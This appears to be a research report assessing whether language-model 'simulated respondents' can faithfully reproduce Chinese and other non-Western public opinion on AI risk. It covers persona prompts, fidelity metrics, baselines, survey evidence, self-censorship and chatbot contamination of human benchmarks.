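# Can language models faithfully simulate non-Western public opinion on AI risk?

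## How a language model is made to answer as a survey respondent

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer an opinion survey as someone else. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a question from a real questionnaire, then records which option it selects. Answers collected from a few thousand such descriptions resemble a poll. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with American political surveys, and researchers now use the terms "silicon samples" and "synthetic respondents". Below, "simulated respondent" means a language model told to answer as a described person or group would, and "simulated public" means many simulated respondents combined to represent a population.

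The question is whether this works for publics outside the West, above all in China, when the survey is about AI risk. AI risk here means any harm people may expect from AI, including lost jobs, surveillance, misinformation, loss of human control and extinction. A wrong answer to this question could do damage beyond survey research, because people on some AI governance projects want to use simulated opinion for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems that serve people with different values.

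Simulated respondents are attractive because surveying people takes time and money. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their values, took from 2017 to 2021. Response rates are falling and costs are rising, according to The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. By contrast, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 11 models each answer a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey as about 100 simulated respondents. The roughly 75,000 answers cost $15.05 in total.

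Pew Research Center reports that some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking the public. The polling firm Gallup is more cautious. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes tests with simulated respondents built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 Americans. Marlar and Ritter see possible uses in trying out questionnaires and modelling groups that pollsters struggle to reach, but they rule out simulated answers for Gallup's published population estimates.

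### From a human survey to a simulated public

Researchers start with a survey that real people have already answered, which serves as the human benchmark for scoring the simulation. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and the World Values Survey, from which it took 16 questions and 91,774 respondents in 63 countries. It simulated a sample of about 100 respondents per question.

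Next, the researcher turns each respondent's recorded traits into a persona prompt, the text that describes the person whose answer the model is to give. Here is one for a Chinese respondent, written for this purpose on the pattern that Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used for Americans:

> Answer the survey question below from the point of view of this person.
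>
> You are a 34-year-old woman. You live in a city in China. You have a university degree and work full time in an office. Your household income is in the middle range.
>
> Question: How worried are you that artificial intelligence will put many people out of work?
> (1) Very worried
> (2) Somewhat worried
> (3) Not very worried
> (4) Not at all worried
>
> Return only the number of one option.

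The words "in China" are the country label. The rest of this prompt could describe a woman in Lyon or Chicago, so any difference between the simulated answers for these women must come from what the model associates with the label.

Researchers must judge how much to include in the description of each respondent. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, simulated attitudes to AI in 27 European countries. They gave the models a long profile that included occupation, life satisfaction, trust in institutions and contact with AI at work, but left out every answer they wanted the models to produce. At the other extreme, Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, used only four traits. With four traits, 500 simulated respondents yield only 57 to 120 distinct prompts,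 and repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly identical, so the nominal sample size is a poor measure of how much information the sample contains.

The method used to collect a model's answers can change the result substantially. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word. "Greedy" decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers with those of real populations on a scale where Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart and Germans and Iranians 0.069. One model, told to reason before answering, was 0.022 away from the American averages under sampling but 0.188 away under greedy decoding, much further than Germans are from Iranians.

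Results can also depend on whether the model sees the whole questionnaire at once. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a South Korean survey in which people rated 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. When the model rated all 36 together, the simulated respondents' ability to tell true claims from false ones correlated at only 0.12 with that of the real people they were based on. When it rated one claim at a time, the correlation was 0.31. Some replies are also unusable. When Chen and colleagues asked a small Llama model for probabilities on the World Values Survey questions, 85% of its replies were invalid.

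Finally the researcher adds up the answers. If the simulated sample contains too many graduates, say, each graduate's answer has to count for less. With $w_i$ as the weight of respondent $i$ and $\hat y_i$ as the simulated answer, the simulated share for option $k$ is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = k]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The shares for all the options together form the response distribution, and the researcher sets it beside the human one.

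### One person, a whole group, or the model itself

The prompt above asks for one person's answer. A researcher could instead skip the personas and ask what percentage of Chinese adults would choose each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach emulation and the second estimation. *BehaviorBench* (2026) makes the same distinction between "simulated" and "verbalized" distributions, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) between "behavior" and "knowledge". A third approach, between these two, asks the model for the probability that one described person would give each answer.

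Models tend to match survey results better when asked directly for a group's distribution of answers than when asked to play individual respondents. On 59 American survey questions about economics, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real response distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with the usual chat-assistant training scored 0.427 when it played individuals and 0.185 when it estimated the group's distribution. The version without that training scored 0.274 when it played individuals. Doudkin found a similar gap. Estimates from one direct question about the population were off from the published percentages by 6.27 points on average, compared with 12.39 for panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. The panels' error fell to 5.34 points when each persona was asked for probabilities instead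 of a choice.

Doudkin points out that a good direct estimate is not evidence that the model can simulate people, because it contains no simulated people. It cannot show which respondents hold which view, or whether those who fear for their jobs also fear surveillance. Its accuracy may also come partly from memorization, because the published tables could have been in the model's training data.

Researchers can also put survey questions to a model without giving it a persona. Libovický did this with four models, using World Values Survey questions, and compared their answers with those of several populations, including China's. This comparison shows which population a model's default answers resemble, but not how the model would answer if the prompt named a country. A model whose default answers are far from Chinese opinion might still describe Chinese opinion well when asked to.

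### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely simulated answers match the human benchmark. Choi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of match, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues distinguish a different set of three. Combining the two schemes gives four kinds.

| Kind of fidelity | What has to match | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Each simulated answer and the answer of the real person behind the profile | Accuracy, mean absolute error, weighted kappa |
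| Distribution | The share of a group choosing each option | Total variation distance, mean absolute error of the shares |
| Group differences | The gaps between young and old, or between Chinese and German respondents | Share of variance between groups |
| Relations between answers | Which opinions and traits go together | Correlations, regression coefficients |

A prompting method can reproduce one feature of real survey answers well and another poorly. In the Korean survey, giving the model five real respondents' answers as examples brought the spread of simulated scores fairly close to the real one, but the links between people's traits and their scores had the right sign for only 58% of traits, little better than chance. Asking about one claim at a time, without examples, got 83% of the signs right but matched the spread much less closely.

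Accuracy is the simplest measure of individual fidelity. For $N$ respondents with real answers $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

It treats "somewhat worried" and "not at all worried" as equally wrong when the truth is "very worried". Mean absolute error gives credit for a near miss by averaging the distance in scale steps:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat y_i - y_i|$$

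Confusingly, the same name also serves for distributions, as in Doudkin's figures above. There it is the average gap between simulated and real shares over the $K$ answer options, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k|\hat p_k - p_k|$. Total variation distance uses the same gaps but halves their sum:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\hat p_k - p_k|$$

This measure is the fraction of simulated answers that would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to agree. Unlike the averaged version, it does not shrink merely because a question has more options. Where the options have an order, researchers often add the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each answer would have to move.

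Some agreement between simulated and real answers comes about by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for that and punishes large misses more than small ones. It is the commonest measure in research on machine-graded essays, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), and Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, apply it to surveys. Let $O_{jk}$ be the share of respondents whose real answer is $j$ and whose simulated answer is $k$, and let $E_{jk} = p_j\hat p_k$ be the share one would expect if the two had nothing to do with each other. Then

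$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,O_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,E_{jk}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues measure group differences with $\eta^2$, the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if it predicts the answer perfectly. They subtract the human value from the model's, so a positive result means the simulation exaggerates how much answers depend on group membership.

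To compare how answers relate to one another, Libovický correlates every pair of questions, once for humans and once for the model, and measures the distance between the two correlation tables. The setup that came within 0.022 of American averages did badly on this test, with a distance of 1.62, while real countries lie between 0.64 and 0.95 from one another.

### Two simulators

Suppose real answers to the question about jobs split 20/50/20/10, from "very worried" to "not at all worried" (the numbers are invented). Simulator A always gives the most common answer, "somewhat worried". Simulator B ignores the persona and picks each answer at random, using the real shares as probabilities.

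A is right for half of the people. B is right when its random draw matches the person's answer, which has probability $0.2^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.34$. The other expected scores are calculated the same way.

| Measure | Simulator A | Simulator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50% | 34% |
| Mean absolute error, in scale steps | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Total variation distance | 0.50 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0 |

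A is the better simulator by both measures of individual error, even though it makes everyone somewhat worried and B reproduces the public's distribution of answers exactly. On any question, always guessing the most common answer is at least as accurate as drawing answers from the true distribution, because the sum of the squared shares can never exceed the largest share. Kappa is the only measure here that shows that neither simulator has information about who holds which view.

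On a question about recent life events, two of the five models Doudkin tested produced no simulated Americans who had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents had. A simulated public could likewise leave out a minority who fear human extinction.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues met a milder version of the trade-off with Europeans' views on what AI does to working life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest individual error of their four language models, but its answers had only 54% of the real spread. GPT-4.1 mini erred more about individuals, kept 79% of the spread, and came much closer to the real distribution. There is a statistical reason for this. One can split the variance of real answers $Y$, given the traits $X$ in the profile, into two parts:

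$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

The guess that minimises squared error is the average answer of people with the same traits. A set of such guesses preserves the differences between people with different traits but loses the disagreement among people who share them. Researchers call this flattening, meaning that simulated answers vary less within a group than real people's answers do. An ordinary statistical model trained to predict individuals also produces flattened answers.

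### Why a score needs a simple baseline

Anyone who knows the most common answer can match Simulator A's 50% without a language model, so a language model that reaches 50% on this question adds no accuracy. A simple baseline is a prediction made without a language model, such as a demographic group's average answer or last year's national result.

Chen and colleagues built several baselines from one half of their human data and tested them on the other half. The main one is a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the American questions, the best language model got 58.9% of individual answers right, the same as the lookup table, while a standard regression got 62.2%. On the World Values Survey questions, the lookup table got about 39% right, and the language models scored 11 to 22 percentage points lower.

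Distributions also need a baseline, and about the weakest is to spread the answers evenly over all the options. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, that baseline scored 0.271, and the three assistant-trained models did worse when they played individuals. A stronger baseline is to use the national result for every subgroup. Doudkin tried this on three narrow demographic groups whose figures nobody had published, and neither the simulated panels nor the direct question beat it.

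Other baselines help show where a model's accuracy comes from. Taday Morocho and colleagues removed only the persona from the prompt. One model's accuracy on American respondents went from 36.6% with the persona to 37.0% without it, and the other's went from 39.8% to 39.1%, so the persona had almost no effect on accuracy. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared language models with a rule that fills in a missing answer by finding the most similarly worded one the person has already given. On a survey about light electric vehicles, the models had no clear advantage over the rule when a fifth of each person's answers were known.

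A simulator may also score poorly on individual answers because the profile contains too little information. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to real people's profiles, and it predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the overall answer frequencies did. If age, job and education predict a person's answers so weakly, no simulator given only those traits can be expected to do much better.

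For Chinese opinion on AI risk, the obvious baseline is the most recent survey of people in China that included the same question. A simulation adds something only if it comes closer to the next survey's result than that old result does.

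## What people in China and other non-Western countries say about AI risk

Two large surveys cover China alongside dozens of other countries, and either could serve as the human benchmark for a simulation. In the newer one, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. It asked, among other things, whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Globally, 59% agreed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI. More than 85% agreed in China and fewer than 45% in the United States, according to the magazine Asterisk, which took both figures from the index. According to a footnote in the index, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not include it in its own reports. Researchers may therefore have trouble getting the full distribution of Chinese responses.

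The other survey is larger and slightly older. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally", and people could answer that the two were balanced. The benefits were greater according to 69% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States. The study's China summary (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater, which leaves about a fifth who thought the two were balanced.

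Chinese opinion stood at 69% in one survey and above 85% in another a few months later. Part of the difference probably comes from the balanced option, and part from the subject of the question. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. Asking a simulated respondent about "AI" does not reproduce that question. A simulated public that matched one of these surveys exactly would miss the other by more than 16 points. The gap between China and the United States varies less, at 34 points in the older survey and more than 40 in the newer one.

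| Country | Benefits of AI outweigh risks, late 2024 (Gillespie and colleagues) | Trust their own government to regulate AI, 2025 (Ipsos, in Stanford HAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 74% | – |
| China | 69% | – |
| Egypt | 61% | – |
| India | 55% | 65% |
| Saudi Arabia | 55% | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 53% | – |
| South Africa | 51% | 55% |
| Singapore | 47% | 81% |
| Argentina | 44% | 61% |
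| Brazil | 44% | 48% |
| Mexico | 42% | 67% |
| United States | 35% | 31% |
| Indonesia | – | 76% |
| Malaysia | – | 73% |
| Thailand | – | 70% |

Whether a country is non-Western is a poor predictor of how its people feel about AI. Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Spain are all at 44%. In Japan, 70% of people feel worried about AI and 37% feel excited, while in China 43% feel worried and more than 80% feel excited. A model that had learned only that people outside the West like AI would simulate opinion well in Nigeria but badly in Japan.

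### Similar worries, different hopes

People in advanced and emerging economies differ much more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. Gillespie and colleagues listed 13 possible harms, from cyberattacks to environmental damage, and asked how concerned people were about each. On average, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned. Even in China, which had the lowest figure of the 47 countries, 67% were. But 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones.

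The top concern was cybersecurity or the loss of human contact in almost every country except China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, where job loss came first or tied for first. People in emerging economies were more likely to say they had experienced or seen job losses due to AI (46%, against 34% in advanced economies).

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, a much smaller study, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic. The researchers also estimated how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit predicted the overall value that people saw in AI. Risk and benefit counted about equally for the Chinese participants (coefficients of −0.463 and +0.484), while benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the Germans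 (−0.337 for risk and +0.715 for benefit).

If that held in larger samples, a simulator that made its Chinese respondents optimistic by having them dismiss risks would get the average right but the relations between answers wrong. Whether it would hold is far from certain, because Brauner and colleagues chose the two countries for easy access to participants, and each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, which left about 13 Chinese ratings per statement. An earlier German-Chinese comparison they cite, by Sindermann and colleagues, gives better support for the general pattern. It found higher acceptance of AI in the Chinese sample but no such difference in fear.

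These opinions can also change quickly. In 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 71% of Brazilians and 72% of Indians told Gillespie's team that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Two years later the figures were 44% and 55%. In the Ipsos data, the share of Indians who said AI makes them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Last year's survey is therefore a weaker baseline for these opinions in these countries than for settled attitudes, and a language model that learned about Brazil from text written in 2022 would be badly out of date.

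### What 1,028 students in Beijing said

Neither of the large surveys includes a question about extinction. The most detailed Chinese evidence on extinction in this report comes from Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. They surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited participants through "Treehole", a pair of online forums, one for current students of each university, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each. They took much of the wording from American polls, so the results can be roughly compared with American ones.

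| Question | Students in Beijing, 2024 | American adults, 2022–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| Pause large-scale AI development for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% to 61% for |
| Worry about AI's effects on daily life | 31% worried, 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agree, 6% disagree | 55% to 82% in favour |
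| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% agree, 61% disagree | – |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% call extinction from AI at least somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% call it at least moderately likely |

The students were more hopeful than Americans about AI in general and less inclined to fear that it could end humanity, but a larger share of Americans had little or no worry about AI in daily life. Corvino and Li call the students' support for regulation their most pronounced result, but it is hard to call that support distinctively Chinese, since one American poll found 82% support.

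The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, as it did when the research group Rethink Priorities put a nearly identical question to Americans. But when the students ranked the dangers of AI against each other, surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first-place votes (27%) and existential risk got the second most. A researcher who saw only one of these rankings could conclude either that the students dismiss extinction from AI or that it troubles them a good deal, depending on which ranking it was.

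The students are young, highly educated and about 60% male, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that they don't represent the Chinese public. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people and graduates trust AI more, so the survey probably overstates Chinese optimism about AI. The students also have better job prospects than most of the country. Unemployment was a top concern in the wider Chinese sample, but the list of AI dangers the students ranked, as Corvino and Li report it, did not include it. The students also differed by university. Those at Tsinghua, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than those at Peking University to think it would overtake humans.

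Corvino and Li report a second Chinese poll that asked about pausing AI, run by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing. Of its respondents, 27% would pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 6% would pause all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among the students. When the same organisation asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for large models used in social services, 91% said yes.

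### Who answers, and what they are asked

Gillespie and colleagues recruited respondents from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. They matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, though not on all three in every country. They did not match on education or on whether people lived in cities. Half of the whole sample had been to university. Stanford HAI notes that the respondents in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than the population.

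The survey's panels seem to overrepresent Nigerians who use AI. Among respondents, 92% of Nigerians and 89% of Chinese use AI at least every few months, well above the average of 58% in advanced economies. Yet Stanford HAI reports that in data on whole populations, AI use rises with income per head. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that the differences between emerging and advanced economies hold after controlling for age and education. Those controls help if the panels have too many graduates, but they can't correct for the absence of people who are never online, because the survey has no answers from them to give more weight to.

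Translation is a bigger problem for the student survey than for the large survey, where one translator put the questions into each language and another translated them back into English as a check. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society on a very large scale, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI", a more familiar term for the most advanced systems. They also print one question as "How worried are you" that AI could threaten the human race but report the results as agreement and disagreement, so anyone putting that question to a simulated respondent has to guess which answer options the students saw.

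Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and this tendency is stronger in some cultures than in others. It could inflate the Ipsos figure, because agreeing is the optimistic answer. It cannot explain the 69%, because respondents to that question chose between benefits and risks instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The students did not agree with everything either, since most of them rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

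Many of these opinions are probably not firm. In China, an average of 69% of respondents across four questions said that current rules and safeguards for AI were sufficient, but only 49% knew of any AI laws or policies in their country. So at least a fifth judged the rules sufficient without knowing of any. Answers of this kind also depend on the question. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, India was the only country where fewer than half of respondents (48%) thought AI needed regulation. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also reports, people had to choose between using AI to advance science and medicine and using regulation to protect industries. India was one of the few countries where more of them chose regulation.

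### Would people in China say so if they were worried?

The Chinese government treats AI as central to the country's future, so respondents may think it wise to sound positive about it. Corvino and Li could not rule this out in their survey. It was anonymous, but participants had to give an ID from WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, to be paid. The results on the two questions Corvino and Li consider political, regulation and cooperation with the United States, matched the government's preferences.

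Still, fear did not stop the students from giving some awkward answers. They ranked surveillance as the top danger, in a country whose government has built camera networks with facial recognition in its major cities. In the general sample, 58% of Chinese respondents said they were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. Neither question mentions the Chinese state, so respondents could have been thinking of other countries.

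Researchers have a method for measuring how many people hide a view, called a list experiment. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and report only how many of them they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is pushing AI too fast". Nobody reveals their answer to any single statement, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive one:

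$$\hat s = \bar c_{\text{four}} - \bar c_{\text{three}}$$

If people agree with 1.3 statements on average in the first group and 1.6 in the second, about 30% hold the sensitive view. If only 10% admit to it when asked directly, the 20-point gap measures self-censorship. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with about 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. The method could therefore detect large-scale concealment but would miss a gap of only a few points.

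### When the human benchmark contains AI

People paid to fill in an online questionnaire can have a chatbot do it. Corvino and Li checked WeChat IDs and internet addresses, which stops bots and people who answer twice, but not a student who pastes the questions into a chatbot. Chatbot answers are a source of error in most survey research, but they are a worse problem when testing whether a model can simulate public opinion, because they make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

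Suppose a fraction $c$ of the answers in the human benchmark really come from language models. Write $p$ for the true human response distribution and $m$ for the distribution of the models' answers. The survey then records

$$q = (1-c)\,p + c\,m$$

If the simulation also produces $m$, its measured distance from the benchmark is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(m,q) = (1-c)\,\mathrm{TVD}(m,p)$$

If AI writes 10% of the answers, every error looks 10% smaller than it is, which is tolerable. At 40%, the benchmark would be close to useless, and readers couldn't detect the problem from the score alone.

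Chinese optimism about AI predates ChatGPT. Corvino and Li cite an Ipsos survey from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, in which 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country polled. Stanford HAI reports a rise of nine points in China between 2022 and 2025, which would put the latest figure at about 87%. AI-written survey answers might explain some of that rise, but they don't explain the high level of optimism in 2022.

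### Optimism or fear of missing the last bus

The essay in Asterisk accepts that the Chinese figures are high but questions what they measure. It starts in the 1990s, when China exposed its state enterprises to the market. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, with the worst losses in the industrial north-east, while the south-eastern coast grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the attitude that came out of those years a "last bus" mentality, in which people see each new trend as their final chance to get ahead and expect no help if they miss it. They once saw English lessons this way, then computer programming, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI.

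Someone with this attitude may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and that they accept and trust it, but they may also be afraid of it. The essay argues that most survey questions are too binary to show which feeling is behind an answer. It cites a survey in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

The objection is a good one against the Ipsos statement, because respondents could only agree or disagree that benefits exceed drawbacks. It is weaker against the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, who asked about optimism, excitement and worry separately, so respondents could report both hope and worry. Many people in other countries did, but China was one of only three countries where fewer than half felt worried. The 69% is also hard to read as people accepting a sacrifice for the good of the nation, another possibility the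 essay raises, because the question about benefits and risks was about the respondent "personally".

Other countries are also a problem for the essay's argument, which centres on mass layoffs. Nigerians are more positive about AI than the Chinese, and Ipsos finds Indonesians about as excited, though neither country has had such layoffs. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can fill gaps in services like health care where doctors are scarce, an explanation that fits more countries. The Chinese respondents to the Ipsos survey were also among the most hopeful about what AI would do for their own jobs and for the job market, which would be odd if their enthusiasm came only from fear of being left behind.

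Still, the fear is real. Job loss ranks at or near the top of Chinese concerns in the larger survey. Some of the students also had mixed feelings about AI, since 80% expected more good than harm and 35% supported a six-month pause, which means at least 15% did both. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees whether they worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work, and half worldwide said yes, so the worry is common well beyond China. One could test the essay's claim by checking whether Chinese employees who see more benefit than risk fear being left behind more often than equally positive employees elsewhere.

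### What a simulation of Chinese opinion should reproduce

The safest finding is that people in China are more positive about AI than Americans are. The gap would remain even if online panels could not reach a third of Chinese adults and none of those adults thought the benefits outweigh the risks. The lower of the two Chinese figures, 69%, would then fall to 46%, still 11 points above the American 35%. Self-censorship alone would close the gap only if about half of the Chinese respondents who gave the positive answer were hiding a different view. The exact Chinese share is much less certain, so a simulated share of 75% would be as good an answer as one of 69%.

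A good simulation should also show that most people in China have concerns about AI, and that job loss is one of the main ones. Pressure to sound positive would lead people to understate their concerns, so any distortion from self-censorship would make the share of concerned people too low. However, that share includes people who are only moderately concerned.

Majorities favour regulation in every Chinese sample, but support ranges from 63% in the general survey to 91% for a mandatory framework. It is hard to say how much of this support is specific to AI without knowing how many people in China would favour government regulation of whatever technology they were asked about. Judging whether a simulated result of 70% is accurate would also require knowing which question was asked.

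The students' answers are not enough to establish what the Chinese public thinks about extinction and loss of control. They come from two universities in one week of April 2024, and the two rankings show how much the apparent level of concern depends on what AI is compared with. Researchers can still use them to test a simulator that is told to answer as a Tsinghua or Peking University student, if it ranks the same lists.

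## The case that simulated publics are good enough to use

People who defend simulated publics argue that language models learn the opinions of many groups during training. A model is trained to predict text, and in much of that text people give opinions while revealing, directly or indirectly, who they are. To predict it well, the model has to learn which opinions are common among which kinds of people. On this view, the right persona prompt elicits the opinions of the group a researcher wants to study.

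### GPT-3 and American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of this idea, on American politics, in *Out of One, Many*. They coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the connections between ideas, attitudes and social background found in real groups of people. They wanted evidence of at least four things. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to guess from an answer what kind of person the model was playing. The answers should follow naturally from the persona prompt. Opinions, traits and behaviour should be related in the simulated data as they are in human data.

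Their method needs less from the model than one might think. Write $V$ for a person's vote and $B$ for their background. Then the share of people who vote a certain way is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Internet users are not a representative sample of any population, so a model trained on their text learns the wrong mix of backgrounds, $P(B)$. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 then had to supply only $P(V \mid B)$, how people of a given background vote. Defenders can therefore accept that Chinese office workers wrote little of a model's training text, because this undermines the simulation only if the model has also learned the wrong opinions for them.

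GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each respondent, including party and ideology, and completed a sentence about whom that person had voted for. Its completions gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. They gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. GPT-3 could not have memorized the 2020 results, because its training text ended in 2019. The simulated vote matched the respondent's actual vote in 85% to 89% of cases.

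In another test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the links between answers differed by only 0.026 on average between the GPT-3 and human data.

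The voting result depends heavily on party loyalty. Among strong partisans, the simulated and real votes agreed 97% of the time in all three elections, but among independents in 2020 they agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A persona prompt for a Chinese respondent probably contains nothing that predicts a view of AI as well as being a strong Republican predicts a vote for Trump.

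Argyle and colleagues limited their conclusions to American politics. They argued that researchers can use a model before collecting human data, or where none exists, once they have shown that it has algorithmic fidelity on the topic. Showing this requires first comparing the model with real people.

### Two-hour interviews

If persona prompts work by telling the model about a person, longer ones should work better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. They also filled in surveys, and two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which gives a rough ceiling for how well anyone could predict them. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the simulator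 and reports these results on the General Social Survey:

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The richer prompts also reduced flattening. Simulated answers had 70% of the real spread with demographic traits alone and 87% with interviews and survey answers. Opinions that correlate only weakly in real people (0.12 on average) correlated too strongly in both simulations, but less so with the richer prompts (0.21) than with demographic traits alone (0.36). The extra information did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for real money, where no prompt did better than guessing the average.

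This strongly supports the claim that models can infer people's opinions from what they say about their lives. It gives much less support to the short persona prompts that most researchers use. Given only demographic traits, one of the strongest models of 2026 was about one percentage point more accurate than a rule that predicts the same answer for everyone.

The interviews also can't easily make up for missing data. A researcher who wanted such a panel for China would first have to interview perhaps a thousand people there, and could ask them about AI risk in the same conversation. The panel would be more useful later, when new questions came up. The interviews might not need to last two hours each, since accuracy fell by only about two points when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript. But they conducted every interview in English and leave open whether the method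 works as well in other languages and cultures.

### Do better models simulate better?

Defenders also expect today's errors to shrink as models improve. The main evidence comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries and tested 45 models on them. For a human distribution $P$, a model's prediction $Q$ and an even spread over the options $U$, the score is essentially

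$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

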